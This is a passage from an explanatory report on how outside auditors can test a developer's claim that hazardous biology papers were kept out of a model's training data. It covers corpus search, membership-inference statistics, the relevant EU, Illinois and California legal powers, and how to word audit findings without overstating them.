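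The auditor can compare a whole document with the corpus by looking up every 13-token sequence in it, as Shi and colleagues did when choosing non-members for OLMo-Detect. On average, 5.31% of the sequences in the documents they accepted still occurred in the corpus, so an auditor should expect a few matches even for a paper that the developer left out. The index also gives the position of each match, so the auditor can open the matching document and check whether it is a copy or only shares a stock phrase.

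A fingerprint search suits a short list of papers better, because it needs no index. The program typically converts every run of, say, 40 words in the papers into a number, then reads the corpus once, looking for runs that give the same numbers. Banaei and colleagues checked their documents this way against 8.3 tebibytes of training data and had to replace 156 of the documents.

Such a search can still find a copy that contains some errors. If one word in ten is wrong, at random, in a 6,000-word paper, the paper will almost certainly still contain 40 correct words in a row. If one word in five is wrong, the chance falls to about 15%. A short excerpt is easier to miss, and neither method will find a translation or a thorough paraphrase. Searching for strain names and catalogue numbers may help, because a paraphrase often keeps them.

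When the developer's claim concerns a kind of content, there is no fixed text to search for. If experts read 10,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing hazardous, up to 0.03% of the corpus could still be hazardous, which is 300,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Reading only the documents that contain suspicious terms would take less work, but it would share the weaknesses of a blocklist.

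The auditor also has to know that the developer trained on this corpus and no other. Membership tests are useful here in their original role, which is to show that a model was trained on particular documents. An auditor can run dataset inference on random documents from the corpus. That would expose a developer who handed over the wrong corpus, but not one who left out a single data source. Traps published on the web, or training records of the kind Liu and Sharma propose, might reveal the missing source.

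### Who can obtain access

The European Commission has the widest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The current text of the Act, on the Commission's *Article 92* page, lets its AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when documents alone are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an interface or other means, including source code.

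Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, this access may include weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. Earlier checkpoints would presumably qualify if employees can use them. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's queries, which would let the Commission test for canaries without revealing them to the provider.

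Neither text mentions training data. The regulation refers to "all the elements" of the model that an evaluation needs, and a provider could argue that the corpus isn't one of them. Article 91 may be a better route because it allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance, which might include a filter log (reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). In either case, the Commission would have to connect the exclusion claim to an obligation under the Act or, for an evaluation, to a systemic risk.

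The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. The company must give the auditor all "reasonably necessary" materials, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

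The Act does not mention checks of training data, but if a company's framework lists a hazard filter among its safeguards, the auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that the filter ran. The auditor has less reason to ask if the framework leaves the filter out. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about following the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

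California enacted its own law on auditors, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive says it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version, describes minimum standards for audits under other state laws. Registration alone doesn't entitle an auditor to see anyone's corpus. A companion law, SB 813, establishes independent organisations to assess AI models from January, but Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

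Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could search the training corpus if the terms of the arrangement allow it.

### An audit of 400 papers

Suppose the developer of a mid-sized model says it did not train the model on any of 400 papers on dangerous biology. It agrees to provide log-probabilities from the model as it was before post-training, but not to let outsiders inspect the training data. Everything that follows is invented, except the results credited to Banaei and colleagues.

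Before training, the developer collected 800 hazardous papers, and an outside custodian sorted them into 400 matched pairs. For each pair, the custodian flipped a coin to decide which paper to remove from the raw data and which to leave for the filter to catch. The 400 papers left in the data make up the list. The developer also trained the model on one paper from each of 200 pairs of harmless biology papers, as positive controls. It then trained a reference model from the same recipe after deleting all 1,200 papers from the data. If the deletion missed the same stray copies as the filter, both models will have trained on them, and the leak will be hard to detect.

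The auditor and the developer first agree on the claim in writing:

> No training stage of this model used a document containing 30% or more of the seven-word sequences in any 300-word passage of the listed papers. Nor did any stage use text that the developer or its suppliers produced from those papers.

They then agree that the auditor will compute the reference ratio on the first 4,096 tokens of each paper, compare the listed papers with their partners, and allow a 5% false positive rate. For planning, the auditor assumes d is 0.6, because Banaei and colleagues measured 0.61 for arXiv papers inserted once. With 400 pairs, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 21% of the papers, but only a 33% chance of detecting a leak of 10%. To detect the smaller leak 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs. Both sides therefore know before the test that this audit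 can't show that almost nothing leaked.

The auditor starts with the easiest check, reading the filter log. If the log shows that the filter let 12 of the papers into training, the developer's own records disprove the claim and the audit can stop. Next, the auditor asks the model to continue each paper 50 times, or 20,000 continuations in all. The auditor learns very little if the model reproduces nothing, but if it reproduces a long and unusual passage, the auditor looks for near-copies that could explain it.

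The main test comes third. Scoring 1,200 papers with two models means processing about 10 million tokens, which takes very little computation compared with training the reference model. A search of the corpus comes last because the developer has to reveal far more, though it might take less computation than training the reference model.

The auditor may also want to name individual papers, which takes 400 tests. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, an honest developer should expect four false alarms. The ranking procedure of Niu and colleagues can cap the expected share of false accusations at 10%. With only 400 comparison papers, though, the auditor could not name any paper unless at least ten of the listed papers scored higher than every comparison paper.

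That is unlikely after a small leak. Banaei and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to arXiv papers, with a cap of 5% and the nearly ideal reference model from their experiment. They named 48 of 1,982 when half of the candidates were members, and none when 5% or fewer were.

Similarly, an auditor who reports an upper limit should choose the method before seeing any scores. If the auditor calculates a 95% limit with each of five methods and reports only the lowest, the chance that it is too low could be as high as 25%.

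### Wording the finding

Suppose first that the listed papers score higher than their partners by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. The auditor could write:

> The model predicts the 400 listed papers better than their randomly chosen partners, relative to the reference model (p = 0.0003, in a test fixed beforehand). This is strong evidence that the developer trained on some of these papers or on near-copies of them. The best estimate is that 28% of the listed papers were included in one of these forms, with a 95% interval of 12% to 45%. The test does not show which papers they were.

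The interval treats the d of 0.6 from the controls as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Now suppose that the average difference is zero. If the auditor knew d exactly, the limit on the leak rate would be 14%. But with only 200 control pairs, the true value could be as low as 0.45. Allowing for this raises the limit to 22%:

> The model predicts the 400 listed papers no better than it predicts their partners. If a listed paper would leave as strong a trace as a control paper, and the partners stayed out of training, this result rules out, at 95% confidence, that more than 87 of the listed papers (22%) leaked into training. It does not show that the developer excluded all 400.

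In the last case, the controls fail. They score higher than their own partners by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the listed papers show no difference either:

> The test did not reliably detect papers that the developer did train on, so its result for the 400 listed papers neither supports nor contradicts the developer's claim.

Even with failed controls, however, it would still need explaining if the listed papers had scored significantly higher than their partners, because only a coin flip decided which paper in each pair the custodian removed.

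Some natural ways of reporting these results would mislead readers:

| Wording to avoid | Problem |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the developer used the papers." | This would be equally true of a test that can't detect anything. |
| "The developer did not train on the 400 papers." | The result is compatible with a leak of up to 87 papers. |
| "There is a 95% chance that the leak rate is below 22%." | The 95% is how often limits calculated this way are correct. A probability for this developer also depends on how suspicious the auditor was beforehand. |
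| "The developer trained on paper 217." | With 400 tests, some papers will score highly by chance, and training on a near-copy can produce the same score. |
| "The model has no dangerous knowledge of biology." | The test measured how well the model predicts certain papers. The model could have learned the same facts elsewhere. |

The auditor should publish the finding with the control results and the number of tests run, including any that produced no evidence. The Illinois law already requires an audit report to describe its methods and the information the auditor reviewed.
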